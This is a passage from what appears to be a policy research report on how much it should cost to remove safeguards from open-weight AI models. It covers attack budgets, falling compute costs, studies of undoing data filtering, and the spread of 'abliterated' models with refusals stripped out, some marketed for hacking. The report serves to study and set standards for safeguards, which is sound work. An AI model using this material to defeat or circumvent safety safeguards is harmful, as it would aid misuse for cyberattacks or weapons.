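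Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing the weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of cases and controlled access was best in 18.3%. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of cases where adversaries found substitutes slowest and 12.9% where they found them fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference, raising controlled access's share from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range to 38.2% in the highest. Commey chose the values for illustration, and the percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges of values and only 7.7% with narrower ones.

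The model treats each person's search for a substitute as independent and excludes events that affect everybody together. This assumption is especially unrealistic for open-weight releases, because every attacker with suitable hardware gains a substitute on the day a developer publishes the weights.

### When there is no open substitute

The peg provides no value for R for the most capable open-weight model, because that model has no open substitute of equal strength. This is a serious weakness, because the first open model to enter a hazard tier is always in this position. For example, the cost of adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro could set Ergo's budget if the two were equally hazardous, but no open model could provide a reference for Kimi's own budget.

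An attacker might try to improve a weaker model until it matches the leader. OpenAI's cybersecurity results suggest that this can fail even with a large budget. Besides the main training run, Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of improving gpt-oss. None raised its score by more than four percentage points, which would not have been enough to match o3. If no realistic amount of spending can give a weaker model the capability, R is effectively infinite.

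The cost of misusing a hosted model could serve as the missing benchmark, since closed models are several months ahead of open ones. But a hosting company can raise that cost at any time, while an open model's developer can't strengthen its safeguard after release. Suppose misusing a hosted model costs $60,000 on the day an open model is released, and removing the open model's safeguard costs the same. If the hosting company then doubles the cost of misuse, the open model becomes the cheapest route, at half the price.

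Without a usable value for R or M, the only upper limit left is the cost of training a model from scratch, and the rule-maker has to base the budget on the attacker chosen for the tier. This is workable, but the budget is then not pegged to the cost of adapting other available models.

### Small increases and careless releases

A rule that compares each release with the newest substitutes can also permit a large increase in risk through many small ones. Suppose a developer may release a model if it scores no more than 4 points above the best existing open model on a test of hazardous biology. Starting from a score of 40, ten releases could reach 80 without breaking the rule. Similarly, if each model's safeguards may be 10% cheaper to remove than the last model's, ten releases could reduce the cost of removal from $20,000 to about $7,000.

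Wallace and colleagues warned of this problem in their study, which counted a lead of a few points as a small marginal risk. They recommended also considering absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach the High or Critical tier without an obvious jump. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and advise developers to periodically review whether the accumulated changes call for a different release threshold. A review is useful only if someone has the authority to tighten the rule afterwards, and by then the earlier models are already public.

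A careless release can suddenly lower the requirement. The US government's CAISI, which tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. In SaferAI's assessment, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. The cost of adapting GLM-5.2 for tasks within its abilities may therefore be close to zero. If the budget were pegged strictly to that cost, later models that are no more capable would need no tamper resistance for those tasks.

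The peg's supporters could reply that this is realistic. If anyone can download a model that already helps, an expensive safeguard on an equivalent model prevents little harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one such model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. If another model could do only the same task at a similar price, making it harder to tamper with would do little to protect Firefox users.

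But that reply applies to one developer acting alone. Suppose two developers release equivalent models, each with a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove. If only one raises this cost to $20,000, attackers use the other model and still pay $1,000. If both raise it, attackers have to pay $20,000. The peg gives neither developer a reason to raise the cost, because each already matches the other. Both would also comply if their safeguards cost nothing to remove. A developer could also release a weakly protected model and later cite it as the substitute for its successor.

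### Fixed baselines and other repairs

A fixed baseline would prevent some of this drift. The rule-maker would choose a date or reference model and compare every later release with it. In the biology example, a second release that scored 48 would exceed the original 40 by 8 points and fail, though it scored only 4 points above the previous model. A careless release after the chosen date would not lower anyone's requirement. No published framework appears to set such a baseline for tamper resistance.

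A baseline fixed at a particular date would become a less accurate measure of what attackers can get. Five years later, a developer might still have to safeguard a capability that dozens of downloadable models provide freely. The choice of date would also be contentious, because the baseline would include any careless releases made before then. A rule-maker could require a public review before moving the baseline, with evidence that the capability had become widely available and that society had adapted to it.

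Another fix is to count a substitute only if its safeguard met the requirement for its tier when it was released. Developers would then no longer benefit from copying a careless competitor or be able to cite their own weakly safeguarded models. Responsible developers would sometimes have to add safeguards that stop few attackers, but the standard would still be in place when the next, more capable models arrived.

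An absolute limit is simpler. If a model could help a small group kill millions of people, its safeguard would have to withstand the attacker chosen for that tier, even if another open model could give the same help. The extra protection would not stop attackers who know about the other model and can run it, but it could stop others. Wasting some protection would do much less harm than letting every developer abandon it after one bad release.

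These considerations suggest using the substitute peg differently at different tiers. Where the possible harm is limited, the budget could be

B = min(A, S*, R*)

where A is the chosen attacker's budget, S* the cheapest from-scratch cost and R* the cost of adapting the cheapest substitute that met the rules. At the tiers where a single success could cause mass casualties, the rule-maker should leave R* out. Developers should still report it, because a low R* would tell governments that strengthening one more model will not be enough.

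## Allowing for falling costs, with worked budgets for three hazard tiers

An attack budget in today's prices goes out of date, because a released model stays public for years while computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. An attacker who can't afford to remove a safeguard now may be able to afford it later. The budget therefore needs a protection period, the number of years that removing the safeguard must stay too expensive for the chosen attacker.

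Suppose the cost of an attack falls by a factor of r every year. An attack that costs C today will cost C ÷ r^t after t years. To keep it out of reach of an attacker with budget A, today's cost must satisfy

C > A × r^t

A safeguard might need to hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000. If costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, removing the safeguard must cost more than $27,000 today, because 1.4³ is about 2.7. If they fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, removal must cost more than $741,000 today, because 4.2³ is about 74.

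Governments and companies can use the protection period to prepare other defences. The examples here assume three years is enough. Longer periods quickly become impractical. If costs fall 4.2-fold each year, a five-year period would multiply the attacker budget that safeguards must withstand by about 1,300.

### How fast costs fall

The factors 1.4 and 4.2 come from older Epoch AI estimates. The lower factor includes only the yearly improvement in computing per dollar. The higher factor multiplies this by 3 to account for algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

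The newer hardware figure is only slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 3.3 over three years, or between 2.5 and 4.6 across the interval. It rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

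These are purchase prices, but most attackers would rent. Rents can rise for months at a time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase for Nvidia's H100 by spring 2026. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that rents were falling. A shortage can protect a safeguard for a while, but a rule-maker can't count on one lasting three years.

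Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that nearly agree, at about 3 to 4 times a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running open models, not on the cost of training them. In February 2026, however, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure for matching a capability that an earlier model has already reached, which is closer to an attacker's situation than advancing the frontier is. Epoch AI lists the same author's overall guess as lower, at 20 times a year. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes no newer estimate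 of the yearly rate.

| Assumption | Yearly factor (r) | Factor over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, older figure | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Hardware only, newer figure | 1.49 | 3.3 |
| Older hardware figure, algorithms 3× | 4.2 | 74 |
| Newer hardware figure, algorithms 2× | 3.0 | 26 |
| Newer hardware figure, algorithms 10× | 14.9 | about 3,300 |
| Newer hardware figure, algorithms 50× | 74.5 | about 410,000 |

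Epoch AI gives several reasons for the wide range. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so researchers have few comparable data points. One of the statistical models also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, and dropping this assumption could lower its estimate by up to a factor of nine.

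These estimates measure the cost of training a new model, not the cost of removing a safeguard. Some of the savings come from better network designs, which an attacker can't apply to already trained weights. Better data would help an attacker, and Epoch AI thinks it may account for most of the progress. A new attack method could also cut the cost suddenly. The hardware rate is therefore a sensible minimum for r when estimating the cost of tampering, while the combined rates apply more directly to the cost of training a replacement.

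### The ceiling falls too

Even a perfect safeguard stops protecting anyone once attackers can afford to train an equivalent model. The time this takes is

t = ln(training cost today ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ ln r

Evo 2, the DNA model that cost an estimated $10 million to train, shows how much depends on r.

| Yearly factor (r) | Years until training costs $100,000 | Years until training costs $10,000 |
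|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 14.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Some published calculations for the 4.2 rate give about four and six years, which is too long. If only hardware improves, a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 could stop an attacker with $100,000 for more than a decade.

The faster rates may not apply to Evo 2, since they come from language models. Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, a modern network design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is general, the cost of training small specialist models may fall more slowly than the cost of training large ones.

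The price of a fixed capability can fall while developers spend more on each new model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5-fold each year. A rule that based the from-scratch cost on the newest models would therefore miss the falling cost of reproducing an older model.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Researchers have measured tamper resistance mostly on small models, while the largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A simple way to extrapolate is

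C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

In this formula, N is the number of parameters, not the number of attackers, and C₀ is the measured cost of removing the safeguard from a model with N₀ parameters. The exponent k, which is unrelated to the k in the severity formula, describes how quickly the cost rises with model size. Compute per token grows in proportion to model size, so k is 1 if a larger model needs the same number of tokens as a smaller one, above 1 if it needs more, and below 1 if it needs fewer.

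The next table starts from a measured cost for a 7-billion-parameter model and shows the k that would, for three years, keep a safeguard out of reach of an attacker with $10,000.

| Cost at 7 billion (C₀) | 70 billion, r = 1.4 | 70 billion, r = 4.2 | 700 billion, r = 1.4 | 700 billion, r = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

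The $200 row uses the common estimate for the attack by O'Brien and colleagues. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single run of that attack costs about $50. Starting from $50, a 70-billion-parameter model would need a k of 2.7 even if only hardware improved. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured is an artefact of how they represented the model numerically. It reproduces the same apparent resistance cheaply in an unfiltered model. If this is right, C₀ for data filtering could be lower still.

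The value of k could plausibly be above or below 1. Larger models learn more from each example and may be better at working out missing knowledge from related subjects, which would help an attacker. But a larger model would also have learned more from the hazardous documents, so filtering them out leaves the attacker with more knowledge to restore.

Three studies from 2026 provide some evidence, all from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. As the models grew, restoring the knowledge took a smaller share of the original training compute. The amount of compute needed could still have grown, because they trained larger models on more text, so training compute rose roughly with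 the square of model size.

The gap between safeguards also widened with model size. The strongest form of filtering removed individual medical words and phrases from the text. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo it as to undo RMU, a leading unlearning method. Undoing the removal of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

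In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as the stand-in. They filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, added a step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of those documents. They call this suppression. The attacker aimed to predict medical research papers as accurately as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size | Tokens to undo filtering alone | Tokens to undo filtering and suppression |
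|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million |

Between the smallest and largest models, k is about 0.9 for filtering alone and 1.8 with suppression, calculated from these figures because Glarou and Jaggi don't report it. The higher value is encouraging because the difficulty of undoing the safeguard grew faster than model size, with little damage to general ability.

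The absolute costs are still tiny. Training the largest model on 2.09 million tokens would take an H100 about half a minute at 40% utilisation and cost two or three cents. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion parameters, undoing the safeguard would cost a few thousand dollars, less than the $27,000 it would have to cost to stop the attacker with $10,000 for three years. Even that estimate assumes that a trend across a ninefold range of model sizes continues for another factor of 680.

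Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins as language models learn patterns in text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. For one broad group of viral proteins, matching an unfiltered model took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOP (10^18 FLOP) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. At $4 per chip-hour, the attack on the 3-billion-parameter model cost $47 to $79.

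Larger models improved faster with each fine-tuning step, but they had further to go, so they needed more tokens in total. The researchers had expected them to need fewer. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, k is between 1.2 and 1.5. It is between 1.5 and 1.9 up to 650 million parameters and between 0.7 and 1.2 above that, so the growth may be slowing. At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on proteins from dangerous pathogens cost less than half as much as recovering it on the broad group.

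Unlike Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens. The results are hard to compare directly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data. There is now some evidence from both protein and language models that larger models cost more to restore, but only suppression and some of the smaller protein models support a k well above 1. These studies measured how well a model predicts text or proteins, which may be a poor guide to whether it can help someone cause harm.

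### Worked budgets for three attackers

The budgets below are illustrative, and no published framework uses them. The attacker has $50,000 at the lowest hazard tier, $1 million at the middle tier and $10 million at the highest. Nearly all the terrorist plots in Zhang's main dataset cost less than $50,000, while $10 million is closer to the budget of the well-resourced team in Anthropic's higher weapons tier. The from-scratch cost is $15 million, the estimate for a model of Inkling's size, and the protection period is three years.

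| Attacker's budget | Cost required today, r = 1.4 | Cost required today, r = 4.2 | Longest possible protection, r = 1.4 | Longest possible protection, r = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0.14 million | $3.7 million | 17 years | 4 years |
| $1 million | $2.7 million | $74 million | 8 years | 1.9 years |
| $10 million | $27 million | $741 million | 14 months | 3 months |

The last two columns show how long a perfect safeguard would last before the attacker could afford to train a replacement model. Three years of protection is possible in principle at both rates against the attacker with $50,000, only at the slower rate against the attacker with $1 million, and at neither rate against the attacker with $10 million. A developer who wanted three years of protection from the best-funded attacker would need something other than a safeguard in the weights, such as not releasing the weights.

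If Epoch AI's newer best guess of 14.9 for r is right, three years of protection against a $50,000 attack would require a safeguard that costs $165 million to remove. Even a perfect safeguard would last only 2.1 years, so the lowest tier's requirement could not be met either.

Even the smallest requirement in the table is far beyond what researchers have demonstrated. Suppose removing filtering from a 6.9-billion-parameter model costs $100. For the cost to reach $137,000 for an Inkling-sized model, k would have to be about 4 if N is the 41 billion active parameters, or about 1.5 if N is all 975 billion. No study cited here has tested which count predicts tamper resistance in mixture-of-experts models.

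### Adding a $100,000 substitute

Now suppose another open-weight model has the same dangerous capability and costs $100,000 to adapt. Every requirement in the table is higher than that, so under the cheapest-route rule the useful strength of the safeguard falls to $100,000 in all three rows. The effect on the attackers differs:

- The attacker with $50,000 can't afford either model at first. If adapting the substitute gets cheaper at the same rate as other attacks, it comes within reach after about two years at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. The safeguard can't provide the full three years.
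- The attacker with $1 million can afford the substitute on the day of the release, so the safeguard provides no protection if the attacker knows about the other model and can run it.
- The attacker with $10 million is in the same position, with enough money left to adapt many other models.

Substitutes should reduce the requirement only where the possible harm is limited. If harm is limited only in the lowest tier, that tier's budget would be $100,000. The middle tier's budget would be $2.7 million at the slower rate and $15 million at the faster one, where it is capped at the cost of training a model from scratch. The highest tier's budget would be $15 million at both rates. Even if safeguards met the capped budgets, the attacker could still train a replacement before the three years were over.

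### Which assumption matters most

Without a substitute, the yearly rate of decline, r, matters most because it compounds over every year of protection. Over three years, a 10% error in the attacker's budget changes the requirement by 10%, while a 10% error in r changes it by about 33%. The rate is also the least certain input. The requirement is 200 times larger for the richest of the three attackers than for the poorest. It is more than 15,000 times larger at one end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress than at the other, although the from-scratch cap removes most of that difference.

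If the rule counts a cheap substitute, the rate no longer affects the required amount in any of the three rows, and the result depends almost entirely on the $100,000. Rule-makers would then do better to measure the cost of adapting existing models, which testers can do now, than to forecast algorithmic progress. If they leave substitutes out, they have to choose and publish a value for r. They can revise it when better estimates appear, but the new value will come too late for models already released.

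## Which attackers each choice fails to stop

A safeguard that meets its attack budget can still fail to stop many people. Some have more money than the budget assumes, and others can get the dangerous capability without paying the cost it measures. Which people the safeguard fails to stop depends partly on whether the rule-maker set the budget as a fixed sum, a share of the from-scratch cost, or the cost of adapting a substitute.

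### States and firms that can train their own models

A state or large company that can afford to train a model from scratch can also afford 1% or 10% of that cost, so no budget set as a fraction of it will stop them. A fixed budget of $1 million won't either. The substitute peg does little to stop these attackers, because they may already have an equivalent model. Under the enabled-actor rule, this failure is acceptable because they could cause the harm anyway.

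The release can still save them money. If training a model of Inkling's size costs $15 million and removing its safeguard costs 10% of that, tampering saves the attacker $13.5 million and the months that training would take. That could matter for a government that can train a model but has never thought it worth the price.

### Groups just above the budget

A group with $1.1 million can defeat a safeguard that withstands attacks costing up to $1 million. The number of such groups depends on how quickly attackers become rarer as resources increase. Under the power law used earlier for the severity rule, the share of missed attackers with less than twice the budget the safeguard withstands is 1 − 2^(−a). That is 29% if a is 0.5, half if a is 1 and three-quarters if a is 2. Doubling the budget a safeguard must withstand could therefore stop a large share of the attackers it would otherwise miss,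 though never all of them.

If the fine-tuning budget that safeguards should withstand is set as a share of the cost of training the model from scratch, the cutoff also depends on what the developer spent. A 1% budget fails to stop a group with $200,000 if the model cost $15 million to train, since the cutoff is then $150,000, but not if the model cost $100 million. If the budget is pegged to a substitute instead, failing to stop a group that can spend more than the cutoff adds little risk if the group knows about the substitute and can run it.

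### People with their own data or knowledge

A specialist who already has the right papers can undo data filtering for little more than the cost of the compute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a radicalised microbiologist with less than $1,000, who would look harmless if the budget counted only money. A fixed sum fails to stop this attacker if it includes the price of data they already own. The substitute peg also fails, because the same papers would make the substitute cheap to adapt.

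Setting the test budget as a share of the cost of training from scratch can work better, if testers spend all of it on compute and give the simulated attacker specialist data for free. A safeguard that survived such a test would stop a specialist with little money, but no known safeguard for language models has come close to surviving one.

None of the three budgets covers attackers who never fine-tune the model. They can put the missing information in the prompt, which filtering does not prevent, or modify the model in other ways.

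### People who wait

An attacker who can afford only a tenth of what it costs to remove a safeguard today could afford to remove it in about seven years if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, or in about 19 months if they fall by a factor of 4.2 a year. A requirement set as a fixed sum or as a share of the from-scratch cost can allow for this by including a protection period.

Waiting for another model may be quicker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. Someone who wanted to run a model with those capabilities privately had to wait only about four months. The substitute peg is weakest against people willing to wait, because it reflects only the substitutes available on the day of release.

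### People who download a stripped version

Once someone publishes a version of the model with its safeguard removed, everyone else can use it for only the cost of downloading and running it. The safeguard can stop those users only if removing it costs more than the richest actor willing to publish such a version can spend, no matter how little money the typical user has.

The number of publishers matters as well as their wealth, since some will be lucky or find a better method. If 1,000 people try to remove a safeguard and each has an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%.

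A thousand is a realistic number. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that published models with their refusals removed between January 2024 and March 2026. These accounts published 3,471 original stripped models, and the survey also found 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the search results and nobody measured its accuracy.

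*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, May 2026), an NPR story, reported over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. The label usually means that someone has edited the weights to remove refusals.

Someone usually publishes a version of a popular open-weight model with its safeguards stripped out. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) examined ten base models and found that other people had already published stripped versions of nine. The researchers then released their own stripped versions of the tenth, with an automatic approval step before download. Very large models are stripped too. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, one Hugging Face account was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 11, 2026. Kimi's developer had released the weights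 only a week earlier.

Download counts are harder to interpret. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) counted 43.1 million downloads of 8,608 modified models by September 9, 2025, though about a tenth of the models had no download figures. The total doesn't show how many people downloaded the models, because one user may download a model many times and a rented server may fetch a new copy whenever it starts. For comparison, one popular unmodified model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. The search terms used to find the modified models also included "roleplay", so some of them may have had little to do with removing safeguards.

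Most models published with their safeguards removed comply with unsafe requests, as their publishers intend. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 such requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

### Who the richest willing publisher might be

Most publishers appear to be hobbyists. 10a Labs found that 61% had published only one stripped model. But companies also take part. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned a well-known producer of stripped models to make a version of a 24-billion-parameter model, and other accounts then published 73 repackaged copies. A company with paying customers may be able to spend far more than a hobbyist, so even the $1 million budget that a forum commenter suggested for the open-source community could be too low. Nobody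 seems to have estimated how much the richest willing publisher would spend.

Firms and governments that can train their own models could also publish a version of this one with the safeguards removed, which would enable many people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The enabled-actor rule excludes these organisations because they don't need the model, but a budget that covers republication can exclude them only if they are unwilling to publish.

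Republishing an adapted model undermines the substitute peg in the same way as a careless release, because it leaves attackers almost no work to do in adapting the substitute. Many popular models are already available with their refusals removed, so a strict peg would require almost no resistance to that kind of removal.

Tse and colleagues point out that running the largest models still takes hardware and skill that some downloaders lack. About 41% of the models and datasets in 10a Labs' survey had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that suits home computers. Hosted services can remove the hardware barrier for larger models. Venice.ai, for example, sells access to one of its stripped models for $0.20 per million input tokens. Such services seemed to be uncommon in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a major marketplace for hosted models.

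### How well hosting platforms remove them

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that a model without refusals was not necessarily designed to do either. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks. It left up another such version from the same account, along with models from other accounts that were advertised for offensive hacking. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently.

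*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader study, suggests that this patchiness is normal. It identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. The site had flagged only 16.5% of them as not suitable for all audiences, and flagged models remain available. Its moderators relied on user reports instead of searching for such models. The total overstates how many safeguards people had removed, because it includes many compressed copies and some models that never had safeguards, including the most downloaded one.

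Removing a model from one site has limited effect once copies have spread. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models on at least one of five other platforms. After 10a Labs collected its data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of the same models remained elsewhere. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms took such models down.

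Platforms could still make casual access harder by acting against a few accounts, because distribution is concentrated. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey, and 20 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. Such action would hinder determined attackers far less, because they need only one surviving copy.

### Removed refusals and restored knowledge

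Nearly all this evidence concerns refusals, which a hobbyist who dislikes them can remove without intending harm. People may be less willing to share models whose hazardous knowledge they have restored, because someone who has assembled a dataset on weapons has good reasons to keep quiet about it.

The closest evidence comes from models trained for particular harmful uses. Lin and colleagues found 413 models whose descriptions mentioned offensive cybersecurity, including several series that companies had published. They also found 398 datasets with harmful content. Language models had generated 55 of these, and 28 came from sources such as Reddit and role-play forums, which are unlikely to contain expert knowledge of weapons.

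Extensive retraining was rare. Of the 562 models whose publishers specified the training method, 523 used cheap methods that change only a small part of the model. Publishers had fully fine-tuned 27 and trained 12 in the ordinary way. Lin and colleagues attribute these low numbers to the money and time required. This gives some support to the idea that fewer publishers would undo a safeguard if doing so took extensive training.

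The evidence doesn't rule out people sharing restored biological knowledge. Lin and colleagues sorted models into ten harmful functions by searching their descriptions for keywords, but none of those functions was biological or chemical weapons. There may also have been little to restore so far, if few capable open-weight models have had such knowledge thoroughly filtered out.

People have shared image generators adapted for a serious crime. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Images may be a special case, because users can easily judge whether the adaptation worked, but the example shows that neither illegality nor the need for special data reliably stops people from sharing adapted models.

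Someone could also restore hazardous knowledge for a legitimate reason. A laboratory might fine-tune a filtered model on virology papers for its own research and publish the result so that others could check its work. It would have the data and money to do this, and no reason to hide what it was doing.

For refusal training, then, the budget should match that of the richest attacker willing to publish, at every hazard tier. For data filtering, a rule-maker has some reason to plan for individual attackers instead, but relying on nobody publishing would be unwise at the tiers where one success could cause mass casualties.

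### Whether a partial barrier still helps

A 2026 Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and favours strengthening cybersecurity in government and industry. But a barrier that eventually fails could still delay attackers, reduce the number competent enough to succeed, or give the authorities more chances to notice them.

The best evidence that delay helps comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits on its own, instead of releasing it generally. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, had arrived by the time the paper was written, about five months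 after Mythos Preview's announcement. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and were judging their own company's decision. The delay also came from withholding a model, and a tamper-resistant safeguard might not have lasted five months. But the case shows that defenders can use a delay of that length when the remedy is a software patch. Preparing for a new pathogen would probably take much longer.

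Republication shortens any delay, because everyone's wait ends when the first publisher succeeds. Suppose 100 publishers work independently to remove a safeguard, and each would need ten years on average, with a constant chance of success at any moment. On average, the first success would come after 10 ÷ 100 years, or about five weeks. If a stronger safeguard made the work take each of them ten times as long, the average wait would rise to a year. A partial barrier can therefore cause a useful delay even against a large community, as long as it slows all of its members and they do not pool their progress.

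Evidence also suggests that difficulty keeps people from tampering. In late 2025 a developer released a tool that made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. 10a Labs found that original stripped models rose from about 89 a month to 338. The total number of publishers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 in four and a half months, or about 90 new publishers a month, compared with about 30 before. Other things changed over the same period, including the supply of models to modify, but the timing suggests that the need for skill had been holding people back.

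It had not kept stripped models scarce, however. The number of new programs built on them began to rise in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as a popular service made models easier to install. Reducing the number of people who can remove refusals hardly affects the supply of stripped models unless almost no one can do it. But when people restore a model's knowledge and keep the result to themselves, each person the barrier stops could mean one fewer attacker.

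Detection is the least convincing benefit. An expensive attack may require someone to rent many chips, buy data or hire specialists, and any of these could leave a record, but the record only helps if someone is looking for it. An attacker who downloads a stripped model doesn't need to do any of these things. Sokhansanj notes that people who repost models may not require the login that the original developer did, so users can download them without being tracked. Attackers may still expose themselves in other ways. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a skyscraper. The claim came to light because a counter-extremism group reported it, not because the model's safeguards were hard to remove.

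Partial barriers are therefore more useful for filtered knowledge than for refusals, and more useful where defenders have a plan for the extra time. The table assumes that a safeguard only just meets its budget.

| Attackers | Fixed sum | Share of from-scratch cost | Cost of adapting a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and firms able to train their own models | Not stopped, unless the sum approaches the from-scratch cost | Not stopped by any share below 100% | Not stopped; may already have an equivalent model |
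| Well-funded groups just above the budget | Not stopped | Not stopped; the cutoff moves with the developer's spending | Not stopped, but could use the substitute anyway |
| People with specialist data or expertise | Not stopped if the sum includes data they already have | Stopped if they can't afford the compute and testers used specialist data | Not stopped; can adapt the substitute cheaply too |
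| People who wait for costs to fall | Delayed if the sum includes a protection period | Delayed if the share includes a protection period | Not stopped once a cheaper substitute appears |
| People who need no fine-tuning | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| People who download a stripped version | Stopped only if the sum exceeds what any willing publisher can spend | Stopped only if the share exceeds what any willing publisher can spend | Not stopped; the peg falls almost to zero once someone publishes a stripped substitute |

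## Testing whether a safeguard meets its budget

The comparison of pegs assumed that the safeguard only just meets its budget. Checking whether it does requires a test, and a safeguard that anyone could remove for $100 can pass a badly designed one.

Testers should first check whether the model needs a safeguard at all. They can fine-tune a version without one as thoroughly as the budget allows and measure how much it helps with the harm in question. If its help stays below ε, the level at which help becomes meaningful, the model doesn't need a safeguard against that harm. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' study of Inkling addressed roughly this question.

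### Fixing the attacker, the failure level and the reference model

If the unprotected version scores above ε, testers write down the attacker's compute, data, expertise, time and number of attempts before they see any results. They should also set ε in advance, because a developer who sets it afterwards can always choose a value just above the highest score.

A convenient way to compare safeguards is to calculate how much of a lost capability an attack brings back:

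recovered share = (score after attack − score before attack) ÷ (reference score − score before attack)

The reference score comes from a model that never had the safeguard. If a protected model scores 25% before an attack and 55% after it, and the reference model scores 65%, the attack has recovered 30 of the 40 points between the protected and reference models, or 75%. The pass mark should be an absolute level of capability, because recovering even half the difference may be too much in a strong model, though recovering all of it may be harmless in a weak one.

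The reference model should go through the same fine-tuning as the protected one, since extra biology training can improve any model. For refusal training or unlearning, the developer usually has a copy from before it added the safeguard. For data filtering, the right reference is a second model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train one with 6.9 billion parameters. Training one at Inkling's size would add roughly $15 million to the developer's costs, and the developer would then have to protect the unfiltered model from theft. An existing model of similar general ability is a cheaper reference, but other differences in its training will make the comparison less clear.

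### Letting an independent team attack

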